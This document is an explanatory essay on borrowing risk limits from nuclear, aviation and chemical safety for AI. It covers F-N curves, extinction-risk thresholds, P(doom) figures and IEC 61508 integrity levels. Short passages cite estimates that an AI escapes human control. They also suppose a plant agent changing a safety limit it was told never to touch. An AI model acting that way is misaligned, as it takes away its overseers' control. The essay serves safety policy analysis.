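An AI developer collects the revenue from its system, but a serious failure could hurt people who have never used it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limits in such cases, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

Nuclear power has the same imbalance between the operator and the people living nearby. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* found that national regulators define the acceptable risk from nuclear power and operators must prove they meet it. American operators must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and the French limit is ten times stricter. The paper found that AI, by contrast, relied mainly on companies governing themselves. In aviation, the interests of airlines and passengers are closer, since passengers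 benefit from the flight as well as bearing most of the danger, and a crash is very expensive for the airline. Even so, the FAA and other public authorities set the failure limits.

The British limits on individual risk are awkward to apply to AI. HSE normally calculates the risk to a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who lives beside the plant. The NRC's individual limit similarly covers people within a mile of a reactor. A model that acts over the internet has no comparable neighbours, and an attack carried out with its help could hit a hospital on another continent. Averaging the risk over everyone in the world would make almost any system look safe. A usable limit would have to name the groups most exposed, such as the patients of a hospital that uses the model.

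The benefits are also hard to weigh. When the NRC set its limits, it compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. Shipping regulators estimated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of the benefits of AI, such as scientific advances.

### Competition between developers

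Competition can change what looks reasonably practicable even when the risk stays the same. Suppose an extra month of testing would prevent £10 million of expected harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must do the testing unless it costs more than £100 million. The developer would therefore have to test if the delay cost £50 million in lost sales, but not if a rival was about to release a similar model and the delay cost £200 million in lost customers.

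British nuclear regulation rules out part of this argument. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether an operator can afford a safeguard, and holds all operators to the same standard whatever their size or resources. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to count customers lost to a rival, or could remove most of the competitive disadvantage by requiring the same month of testing from every developer. However, nuclear regulators have little experience of races between companies. Fingleton complains that many British nuclear companies are close to monopolies and have too little incentive to move quickly or cheaply.

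Aviation is the better comparison because manufacturers compete hard under the same certification rules, though those rules have not always been enough. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a rival Airbus model and fitted it with flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA already had a rule against catastrophic single failures, but Boeing had underestimated how dangerous the fault was, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff.

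Competitors can also have a shared interest in restraint. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American support for nuclear power fell to 46 per cent, from 69 per cent two years earlier, so one plant's failure hurt the whole industry. It took this accident for the operators to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they did within the year to improve safety. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, suggests in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies could similarly evaluate one another's models before release. But he says private coordination works only under public authority, and could otherwise become a cartel or a publicity exercise.

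### Good practice that does not exist yet

The British scheme relies mainly on good practice, which sets the minimum whatever the estimated risk and limits arguments based on cost. AI has no settled equivalent. Developers test their models for dangerous behaviour, but nobody has agreed how much testing is enough for a given use. When good practice is missing or inadequate, HSE falls back on a further risk assessment, often with a comparison of costs and benefits. That requires an estimate of accident frequency, and Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates highly unreliable for advanced AI, because there are few past incidents and researchers don't understand well why the systems fail.

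Aviation regulators could start from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators used these figures to set the overall objective behind the one-in-a-billion limit. Nuclear power had too few accidents for this, so engineers estimated the frequency of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. HSE published its bands in 1988, more than 30 years after Britain's first commercial-scale nuclear power station opened. An AI developer has neither a long accident record nor parts with known failure rates.

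In its plans for nuclear regulation, the UK government expects operators to identify good practice themselves, including from other hazardous industries. An AI developer could likewise borrow from such industries independent review, incident reporting and control over who may change a system. The danger is that a small group of companies would set their own minimum standard and could lower it together. HSE guards against this by deciding for itself whether an industry's existing practice is good enough, and it does not accept scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay precautions.

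## How are rare disasters with many deaths judged, and what would that imply for AI?

A limit on each person's risk does not limit the total number of deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing somebody through a technical fault. A carmaker that sells 1,000 of them can expect one death in a century. If it sells 10 million, it can expect 100 deaths a year, although each owner runs the same risk. Regulators therefore look at societal risk as well as individual risk, particularly where one accident could kill many people. Their usual tool is the F-N curve, a graph of the expected yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people.

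### From a list of accidents to a curve

Suppose the pressure vessel stands on a chemical site next to a housing estate, and analysts have found four accidents that could kill residents.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency per million years | F: accidents with N or more deaths, per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas leak | 1 | 100 | 132 |
| Warehouse fire | 5 | 20 | 32 |
| Vessel burst | 20 | 10 | 12 |
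| Large toxic release | 100 | 2 | 2 |

To find F for 20 deaths, the analyst adds the frequency of the vessel burst to that of the toxic release, since both kill at least 20 people. A real analysis has many more rows, because the same release kills different numbers of people depending on the wind and the time of day.

The regulator then compares the curve with a criterion line:

F = C / N^a

C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and a is the slope of the line on a logarithmic graph. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. TU Delft calls this risk neutral. A slope of 2 is risk averse and requires the accident to be a hundred times rarer. The argument for the steeper slope is that the public may consider one explosion that kills 1,000 people worse than 1,000 separate fatal car crashes.

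The slope also determines which accidents may cause most of the deaths. Under a slope of 1, accidents that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people may account for as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 10 to 100. Under a slope of 2, they may account for only a hundredth as many.

### The British and Dutch lines

Britain's limit is a single point rather than a line. HSE proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from local industrial installations just tolerable after improvements.

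Drawing a line through the point requires choosing a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of major chemical sites and assumes a slope of 1, which makes C equal to 0.01. It adds that researchers had questioned building extra aversion to large accidents into the mathematics, and it directs inspectors to use the expected number of deaths instead.

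The Dutch line for individual industrial installations is F = 0.001 / N², so it starts ten times lower and falls twice as steeply. Dutch authorities use it as a reference, not an absolute limit. They must justify a risk above the line and also explain why a risk below it is acceptable.

The imaginary chemical site is well within the British line. At 100 deaths, that line allows 100 accidents per million years, and the site has 2. The Dutch line allows only 0.1, so the site's rate is 20 times the limit. The site also exceeds the Dutch line at 20 deaths, but not at 1 or 5. *Societal risk criteria*, an overview by the consultancy TÜV, reports that national regulators' upper limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and describes the Dutch one as so strict that its merits are questionable.

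### What the lines give for a million deaths

Nothing in the formula stops at 100 deaths, so anyone can extend both lines to the sort of catastrophe that people fear from AI.

| Deaths in one accident | British point with slope 1 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a billion years |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million years | 1 in 10¹⁵ years |
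| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 800 billion years | 1 in 6 × 10²² years |

This is only an exercise, because both criteria are for single industrial sites and no chemical plant could kill a million people. HSE warns that its figure may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports crowd. The exercise still shows how much depends on the slope. The two lines differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and by a factor of about 80 billion at the world's population.

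In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent did a similar calculation for a real decision. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its heavy ion collider in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the planet into strange matter. One group of physicists calculated from astronomical evidence that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this a safe and stringent bound. Kent multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that nobody would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

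Kent then derived a consistent limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept a risk above 1 in a million per year of killing about five people. Scaling that in proportion to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and Kent argued that the acceptable risk of global catastrophe should be far below this. The 10⁻¹⁵ limit is more than a thousand times stricter than the extended British line, even though both use a slope of 1, because the radiation rule starts from a much stricter limit.

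Kent's figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound, not an estimate. The astronomical evidence was consistent with zero risk, and the physicists had theoretical reasons to think the risk was zero. Kent claimed only that the bound was not reassuring by itself.

### Numerical limits proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a limit on the risk of extinction from AI by analogy with nuclear power. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as saying that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, also attributes the 1 in 100 million limit to Russell, but gives the meltdown figure as 1 in a million. Both meltdown figures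 are much stricter than the American core-damage limit of once in 10,000 years.

Stuart Russell wants developers to prove before release that the risk of losing control is below the limit. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, roughly as an F-N line does for deaths.

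Russell's limits are looser than the extended British line. That line allows a rate of 1 in 100 million per year for an accident that kills a million people, whereas Russell would allow the same rate for one that kills everybody. For an accident that kills everybody, the British line is 800 to 8,000 times stricter than his range. The gap narrows if his limit covers all AI systems together, because the British line applies to each site separately. If 1,000 sites each used the full allowance, their combined risk would be about 1 in 800 million per year, which is within Russell's range.

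News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three students recommend that companies calculate their "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark does not propose a limit for this probability. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he estimated it at 90 per cent.

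The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, which had to consider whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, Compton reportedly said that the calculated risk was slightly below the maximum acceptable level. Kent gives this maximum as three in a million, while both reports on Tegmark's proposal give it as one in three million. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a figure, because the wartime analysis contained no estimate of probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, the physicists instead checked whether the reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that they could not. They were reassured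 because they understood the mechanism, and researchers lack that understanding for AI.

AI law has so far been more specific about severity than about likelihood. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether it could contribute to more than 50 deaths, the same number as in the British criterion, but sets no yearly frequency for such an event.

### Stated probabilities of catastrophe

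People in the AI industry often give their "P(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity. The 2025 article that quotes Russell lists 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, 20 per cent for Elon Musk and 10 per cent for Google's Sundar Pichai. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

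Russell says that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which would fit a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Pichai's P(doom) of 10 per cent is 10 million times Russell's looser limit. However, that limit is per year, while P(doom) usually covers an unstated number of years. Spreading the 10 per cent over a decade reduces the ratio to about a million.

The stated probabilities are personal judgments, and critics doubt they are evidence of anything. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI argue that people should examine how a catastrophe would actually happen and check the mathematics behind precise-looking claims. Homeland Security Newswire objects that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any cost of avoiding it looks tolerable.

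The point about severity is right, but it isn't an objection to F-N lines, which treat severity and probability separately. A larger number of deaths (N) makes the limit on frequency stricter but doesn't change the estimate of how likely the disaster is. If the analyst gives extinction a finite value, preventing it doesn't justify unlimited spending, and the amount it does justify depends almost entirely on the probability. At HSE's £1.3 million per death prevented, eliminating a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing 8 billion people is worth about £11 million a year. Eliminating a 1 per cent yearly chance is worth about £107 trillion a year, roughly what the whole world produces. HSE's value is meant for small risks, so this calculation, too, is only an illustration.

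Homeland Security Newswire and Russell disagree mainly over who must supply the evidence. The Newswire places that burden on people who make extraordinary claims of danger, while Russell places it on the companies that want to release the systems. If Russell is right, a company could not meet the limit just by showing that a 10 per cent estimate is poorly supported. It would have to show that the true figure is about a million times lower.

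### Can anyone estimate the frequencies?

An F-N curve needs a frequency for each accident, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate one. Nuclear regulators heard a similar objection. HSE recalls that many experts thought nuclear risks too uncertain to quantify, and replies that the public should have an accurate account of them anyway. But nuclear engineers could work from component failure rates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach assumes analysts can list the ways a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for AI systems in open-ended settings.

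Their paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares two substitutes. In the first, by Murray and others, analysts build scenarios from representative attacks, each with a type of attacker, method and target. For each scenario, they estimate how often somebody would try the attack, how likely the steps are to succeed, and how much harm would follow. They set a baseline from past attacks, and experts then judge how much a model's score on, for example, a test of hacking skill should raise each number. A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges many times to get a range for the expected yearly damage. Each scenario is like one row of the table for the chemical site, with a wide margin of error on both numbers.

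The second substitute is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. It might link the attacker's skill and the strength of the target's defences to the probability that the damage crosses a set limit. Regulators could then tie a pause in deployment or an audit to that probability. A network can represent one skill that helps at several stages of an attack. But without extensions it cannot represent feedback, such as defenders adapting to new attacks, and the number of probabilities that experts must supply can grow exponentially with its size.

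Most current models avoid that burden by assuming their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps, each succeeding half the time. The whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time if the steps are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if one underlying skill decides all five. An error like this could move a scenario from one side of a criterion line to the other.

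The data are weak too. Tests can show what a model is able to do, but not how often people would use it to cause harm. Incident records seldom show how much AI contributed. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will get harder to find out how often attacks succeed without it, which is the baseline for measuring what AI adds. Expert judgment can fill some gaps, as it does in nuclear safety and terrorism research, but experts struggle when they have no data to check their estimates against.

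Jackson and colleagues still see value in building the models, because doing so exposes assumptions and identifies the steps where a safeguard would help most. This is a more modest use than testing whether a system meets a limit of 1 in 100 million. Koessler and colleagues warn that such limits could also encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. They recommend that, for now, risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

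### When the argument is less reliable than the estimate

Better data would not remove another difficulty with very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

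where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that a scientific argument is flawed is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Errors can come from the theory, from the model that applies it, or from the arithmetic. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored reactions in one form of lithium. The Brookhaven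 strangelet argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in that argument. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies in space, but nobody would be left to observe a place that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was still below 10⁻¹² per year. Confidence about very small probabilities has remained common in physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

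Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty tends to raise a stated risk of one in a billion, because almost any alternative value is higher. They agree that in general it could just as easily lower a risk as raise it. The correction makes little difference to a stated risk of 10 per cent.

This creates a problem for anyone trying to meet Russell's limit. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction each year. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and without it a reasonable observer would put the risk at 1 per cent per year. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000 per year, which is 1,000 times Russell's looser limit. The collider physicists were in a better position because there was little reason to expect a disaster even without their safety argument.

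A second, equally reliable argument would reduce the developer's figure to about 1 in 100 million if the two did not share a weakness, such as reliance on the same tests. The safety analysis that Mangano co-wrote took this approach. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that did not could not shed their electric charge in the way a disaster would require, and that observations of dense stars ruled out dangerous growth even if both earlier points failed. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a risk model against smaller, more common accidents and asking a separate team to argue that the danger is real.

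### Is extinction just a very large N?

The extended lines count extinction as 8 billion deaths. Kent also counts the people who would otherwise have been born. If 10 billion people were alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lived 100 years, the loss would be 10¹⁷ lives, and Kent's limit would tighten from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year. Ord and colleagues likewise suggest that the loss of future generations may be the largest part of the harm.

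Kent accepts that this is controversial, partly because it is unclear who bears the loss if those people never exist. He suggests asking instead whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone on a planet that stayed fit for life. People who answer no will not accept the stricter limit, and Kent thought there had been too little debate to know which view most people hold.

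Breakthrough Journal, by contrast, argues that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety. It cites a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that concluded a nuclear war started with AI's help would not cause extinction because there are too few warheads, though it could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. An F-N curve would cover such a war because it sets a frequency limit for every size of accident. A single extinction threshold like Russell's would miss it unless governments also set limits for smaller disasters, as he has asked them to do.

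Kent's stricter figure would also be impractical for AI. No argument could reliably establish a risk as low as 10⁻²², so a regulator who adopted it would in effect ban the technology. Kent accepted that strict limits might prevent some experiments, but he acknowledged that a small chance of a discovery that saved many future lives could count in an experiment's favor. Many people expect such discoveries from AI, so its benefits are harder to ignore than those of a particle collider.

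### Dividing one limit among developers

The British criterion applies to each site, so the national risk grows with the number of sites. If Britain had 1,000 sites at the limit, it could expect an accident killing 50 or more people every five years. Dutch experts on flood defences addressed this by starting from a national limit and dividing it up. TU Delft gives their formula for each site's C, assuming a slope of 2:

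C = (100β / (k√n))²

Here n is the number of independent sites, and k, set at 3, measures aversion to large accidents. β reflects how voluntary and beneficial the risk is, and ranges from 100 for mountaineering to 0.01 for living near a factory that brings the neighbours no benefit. With 1,000 sites and a β of 0.03, C is 0.001, the value used in the Dutch line.

Because C is inversely proportional to n, a country with few sites can allow each one more risk. With the same β and five AI developers, C would be 0.2 for each, 200 times looser than for a chemical plant. A sixth developer would reduce each share by a sixth, so the regulator would have to tighten existing companies' limits whenever a new one entered the market. Equal shares would also give a company with ten thousand users the same allowance as one with a billion. Since a model released in one country can do harm in others, governments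 would first have to agree on a total allowance.

The formula assumes that the sites fail independently, which is mostly true of chemical plants in different towns. AI developers that use similar data and training methods could share a flaw, and if their systems failed together, the deaths would count as one large accident instead of several smaller ones. With a slope of 2, an accident five times as large has to be 25 times rarer, so a limit that ignored shared flaws would be too loose.

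## Do integrity levels apply to software and machine learning?

Every limit discussed so far is a frequency, and software has no wear-out rate from which to calculate one. Engineers can test a thousand springs and count how many break, but a thousand copies of the pressure vessel's shut-off program are identical, so they learn no more from testing every copy than from testing one.

### Systematic capability

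IEC 61508 grades how people develop the software, on a scale of systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4. A component with SC 3 gives enough confidence against systematic failure for functions up to SIL 3, provided that engineers install it as its safety manual instructs. The SIL is what the plant needs, while the systematic capability is what the component's developers have achieved. The two are easy to confuse, and IEC lists a clearer distinction between them among the changes in the third edition.

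The SIL determines which techniques developers should use. These examples come from IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's software part written shortly before the first edition.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the program into modules | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Writing the requirements in mathematical form | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
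| Using only a restricted part of the programming language | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Probabilistic testing | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique, or use one that is not recommended, should record their reasons and agree on them with the assessor.

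Manufacturers turn such recommendations into fixed rules. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university text, gives the example of ABB's industrial controllers. Engineers may program them in a language of step-by-step charts only for functions up to SIL 2. A second language is available up to SIL 3, but safety programs in it may not contain loops. Loops can make it hard to prove that a program will finish in time.

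Independent assessors then review the work. In the process industries, they must do this before the plant starts up and periodically afterwards, for example every five years. According to Lundteigen, one or two people typically prepare for a few days and spend a day or two on site, where they question staff and spot-check documents such as the hazard analysis.

According to Lundteigen, the development rules are meant to make the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the SIL's target. The probability calculated earlier for the shut-off valve, λT / 2, therefore covers only hardware failures. It is right for the whole function only if the rules have worked, which the calculation does not test.

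### Aircraft and weapons

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has five software levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. The standard warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so engineers can't enter a failure rate for software in an aircraft's safety calculation as they would for a pump. When they check a design against the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, the calculation therefore leaves out software errors.

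The US Department of Defense takes a similar position in its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which says that the probability of a software function failing is difficult to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers instead rate how much control the software has over the hazard. This rating and the severity of the possible accident together determine how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software. Software that acts when nobody can step in gets the strictest control rating, and software that only supplies information to a person gets a much lower one. This approach suits AI agents better than the SIL scale because it grades autonomy and needs no failure rate.

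In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), the British safety consultant Felix Redmill criticised the way engineers use SILs. One misuse he described is assuming that software achieves a SIL's failure rate because its developers followed the methods for that SIL. The 1997 draft similarly warns that choosing techniques from its tables does not guarantee the required integrity. For hardware, each level's limit on the failure rate is ten times lower than that of the level below. For software, the choice of techniques rests on expert judgement, and moving from SIL 3 to SIL 4 methods may make failures half as common or a hundred times rarer.

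### Is software failure a matter of chance after all?

Some reliability engineers object that software does have a failure rate, because its inputs vary. Suppose the shut-off program has a bug that makes it ignore the pressure reading whenever two alarms arrive in the same second. The program does the same thing every time this happens. But if it happens on 1 in 1,000 demands, the function fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and to the people in the canteen this is no different from a valve that sticks at random. In general,

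p = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that makes the program fail

where P(x) is the probability that a demand presents input x. IEC 61508 partly accepts this view, since it recommends probabilistic testing, in which testers draw inputs at random as the plant would produce them and count the failures.

The objection is correct, but the failure rate depends on both the program and the plant. In a plant with more alarms, the same program might fail on 1 in 50 demands. A carefully measured rate could therefore be wrong for the next customer, or for the same customer after a change in the process. The refusals in DO-178C and MIL-STD-882E make most sense as claims about evidence. The rate exists, but at the strictest levels nobody could run enough tests to establish it, and it might soon change.

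Operating records have a similar weakness. Exida, a certification company, suggests that manufacturers collect 30 million hours of use across at least 10 applications before relying on field experience. A thousand devices running continuously would need about 3.4 years to reach that total. Lundteigen warns that a software upgrade can invalidate the record, and AI developers often replace a model within a year.

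Machine learning fits the probabilistic view better than ordinary software does in one respect. Nobody expects a network that detects pedestrians to be free of errors, so its developers already measure how often it misses one, while ordinary programs usually have no measured failure rate. But the network's miss rate applies only to situations like those in the test set, and it doesn't account for people who search for inputs that make the system fail.

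### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

The current edition of IEC 61508 has a reputation for banning AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) says that it "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, and Lundteigen writes that it does not permit AI. This reputation comes from a single row in a table of software design techniques, which was already in the 1997 draft. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post about the 2010 edition, reports the same grades as the draft, with no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level.

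The full name of the row is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The rows around it cover other ways for a system to cope with faults, such as continuing with reduced functions or reconfiguring itself while running. The standard's description of the technique, which Analog Devices quotes, calls AI an efficient way to support "supervisory actions". On its face, the row covers AI that watches a system and corrects its faults, not a neural network that reads the pressure and decides whether to close the valve.

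The row covers only one use of AI, and "not recommended" still lets developers justify that use to an assessor, so the row is not a ban on AI. A neural network that closed the valve would have difficulty meeting other parts of the standard. Lundteigen explains that the training data specify the network's behaviour only implicitly, so an assessor has no clear specification to check it against. Reviewers can't read the network as they would read code, and it may behave unexpectedly in situations missing from the training data.

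*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, describes the same gap. The methods used to build AI differ so much from those in the safety standards that developers can't show compliance in the usual way and will need alternative safety arguments. Where no agreed good practice exists, the IET suggests arguing from first principles, with a precautionary approach when the consequences could be severe.

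### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC published a technical report on the problem, TR 5469, in January 2024. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report provides guidance, not requirements, and starts from the principle that a system must reach the same level of safety whether or not it contains AI.

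The report classifies AI by how a safety system uses it and by how well developers can check it. This table gives examples of the usage levels for the pressure vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network reads the sensors and closes the valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | A network warns technicians that the valve may be sticking |
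| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps write the shut-off program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | An AI tool helps write a display that advises the operator |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI agent sets the pump's speed |
| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated so that it can't affect it | An AI system drafts the canteen's menus on a separate network |

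The agent on the night shift is at level C because it changes how often the pressure passes the limit. In the earlier example, the pressure passed the limit once in five years, so the shut-off function could fail at most 5 times in 10,000 demands. If the agent ran the pump harder and the pressure passed the limit once a year, the function could fail at most once in 10,000 demands, which is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

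The agent's permissions matter as well. An agent that could change the pressure limit in the safety computer would have direct influence over the safety function. Level C would then be too lenient, even if the agent had instructions never to use that access.

The technology class depends on how far developers can check the AI. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II they are not, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, even additional methods are not enough.

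| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known when the report came out |
| Usage level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

For usage levels A1 to C, the table also assumes that the AI learns only during development. A system that keeps learning after assessment gradually moves away from the behaviour its developers tested.

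One product can contain parts from several classes. The software libraries that perform a neural network's arithmetic can be in Class I, because reviewers can inspect them like any other code. The trained model that runs on them is more likely to be in Class II or III.

An annex to the report compares the technique tables of IEC 61508 with machine learning, and many of the techniques work for the libraries but not for the model. Test coverage, for example, measures how much of an ordinary program the tests have run, because a branch that no test has reached may contain a fault. A neural network has few branches and puts almost every input through the same arithmetic, so a single image may run the whole program. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the network will treat the next image.

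### A car and a warehouse robot

Both worked examples in TR 5469 are neural networks at usage level A1, and the report puts both in Class II. The first interprets images from a car's camera. The second works out distances from camera images so that a mobile warehouse robot can stop before it hits something.

The analysts list the properties each network should have. The robot's network, for example, must cope with a warehouse that differs from its training images and with small disturbances in the picture. They consider these properties at three stages: when the system takes in data, when it learns from the data, and when it produces an output. Then they look for ways to check each property. For the car, two people might independently mark the lane boundaries in every training image, while a third checks a random tenth of the images.

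Some properties are hard even to state. A requirement to detect every pedestrian, for example, depends on someone listing what pedestrians can look like, including people in wheelchairs. The methods listed for choosing the car's training images are careful selection by hand and active learning, in which people label the images the network would learn most from.

These methods are sensible, but neither produces a failure rate, and the examples don't show that either network reaches a particular SIL. The report's own definition of Class II requires methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. A list of relevant methods is weaker evidence than a demonstration that they achieve it, and a developer could draw up a similar list for almost any model.

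### Cars that work as designed

Suppose a car's camera and software work correctly, but the network misses a person in a wheelchair because few wheelchairs appeared in its training images. Nothing has broken, so this accident falls outside the faults that ISO 26262 was written for. Carmakers use ISO 21448 for such cases, which include most AI failures. This standard, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise because a system doesn't perform well enough even when it works as designed.

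Sovrano and Masetti found no mention of AI in ISO 26262. ISO has since filled the gap with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles published in December 2024. According to eeNews Europe's *How AI impacts the qualification of safety critical automotive software*, written when the specification was still a draft, its purpose is to define good practice that lets AI developers meet the objectives of ISO 26262.

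### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 is set to adopt the technology classes. The draft scope of Part 1 covers Class I software, and it covers Class II software if developers also meet the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, which builds on TR 5469. It doesn't cover Class III software, though according to a note, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class.

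That note could mislead buyers. A company could truthfully advertise that its Class III model runs on SIL 3 hardware, but this would mean only that the computer is unlikely to corrupt the model's calculations. The computer would carry out a dangerous decision by the model just as reliably as a safe one.

The final vote has not closed, and the published text could still differ from the draft. The third edition's catalogue entry uses the phrase "software technology class" but doesn't repeat the draft's wording on each class. TS 22440 may not be ready when the edition comes out. Its third part is a collection of examples with the same main title as ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. That part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If TS 22440 is late, developers of Class II systems could have a new standard that depends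 on an unfinished one.

IEC keeps the older approach to ordinary software. The 2025 draft of Part 3 still has an annex for selecting techniques and another on the properties that give software its systematic capability.

### Which class does a large language model belong to?

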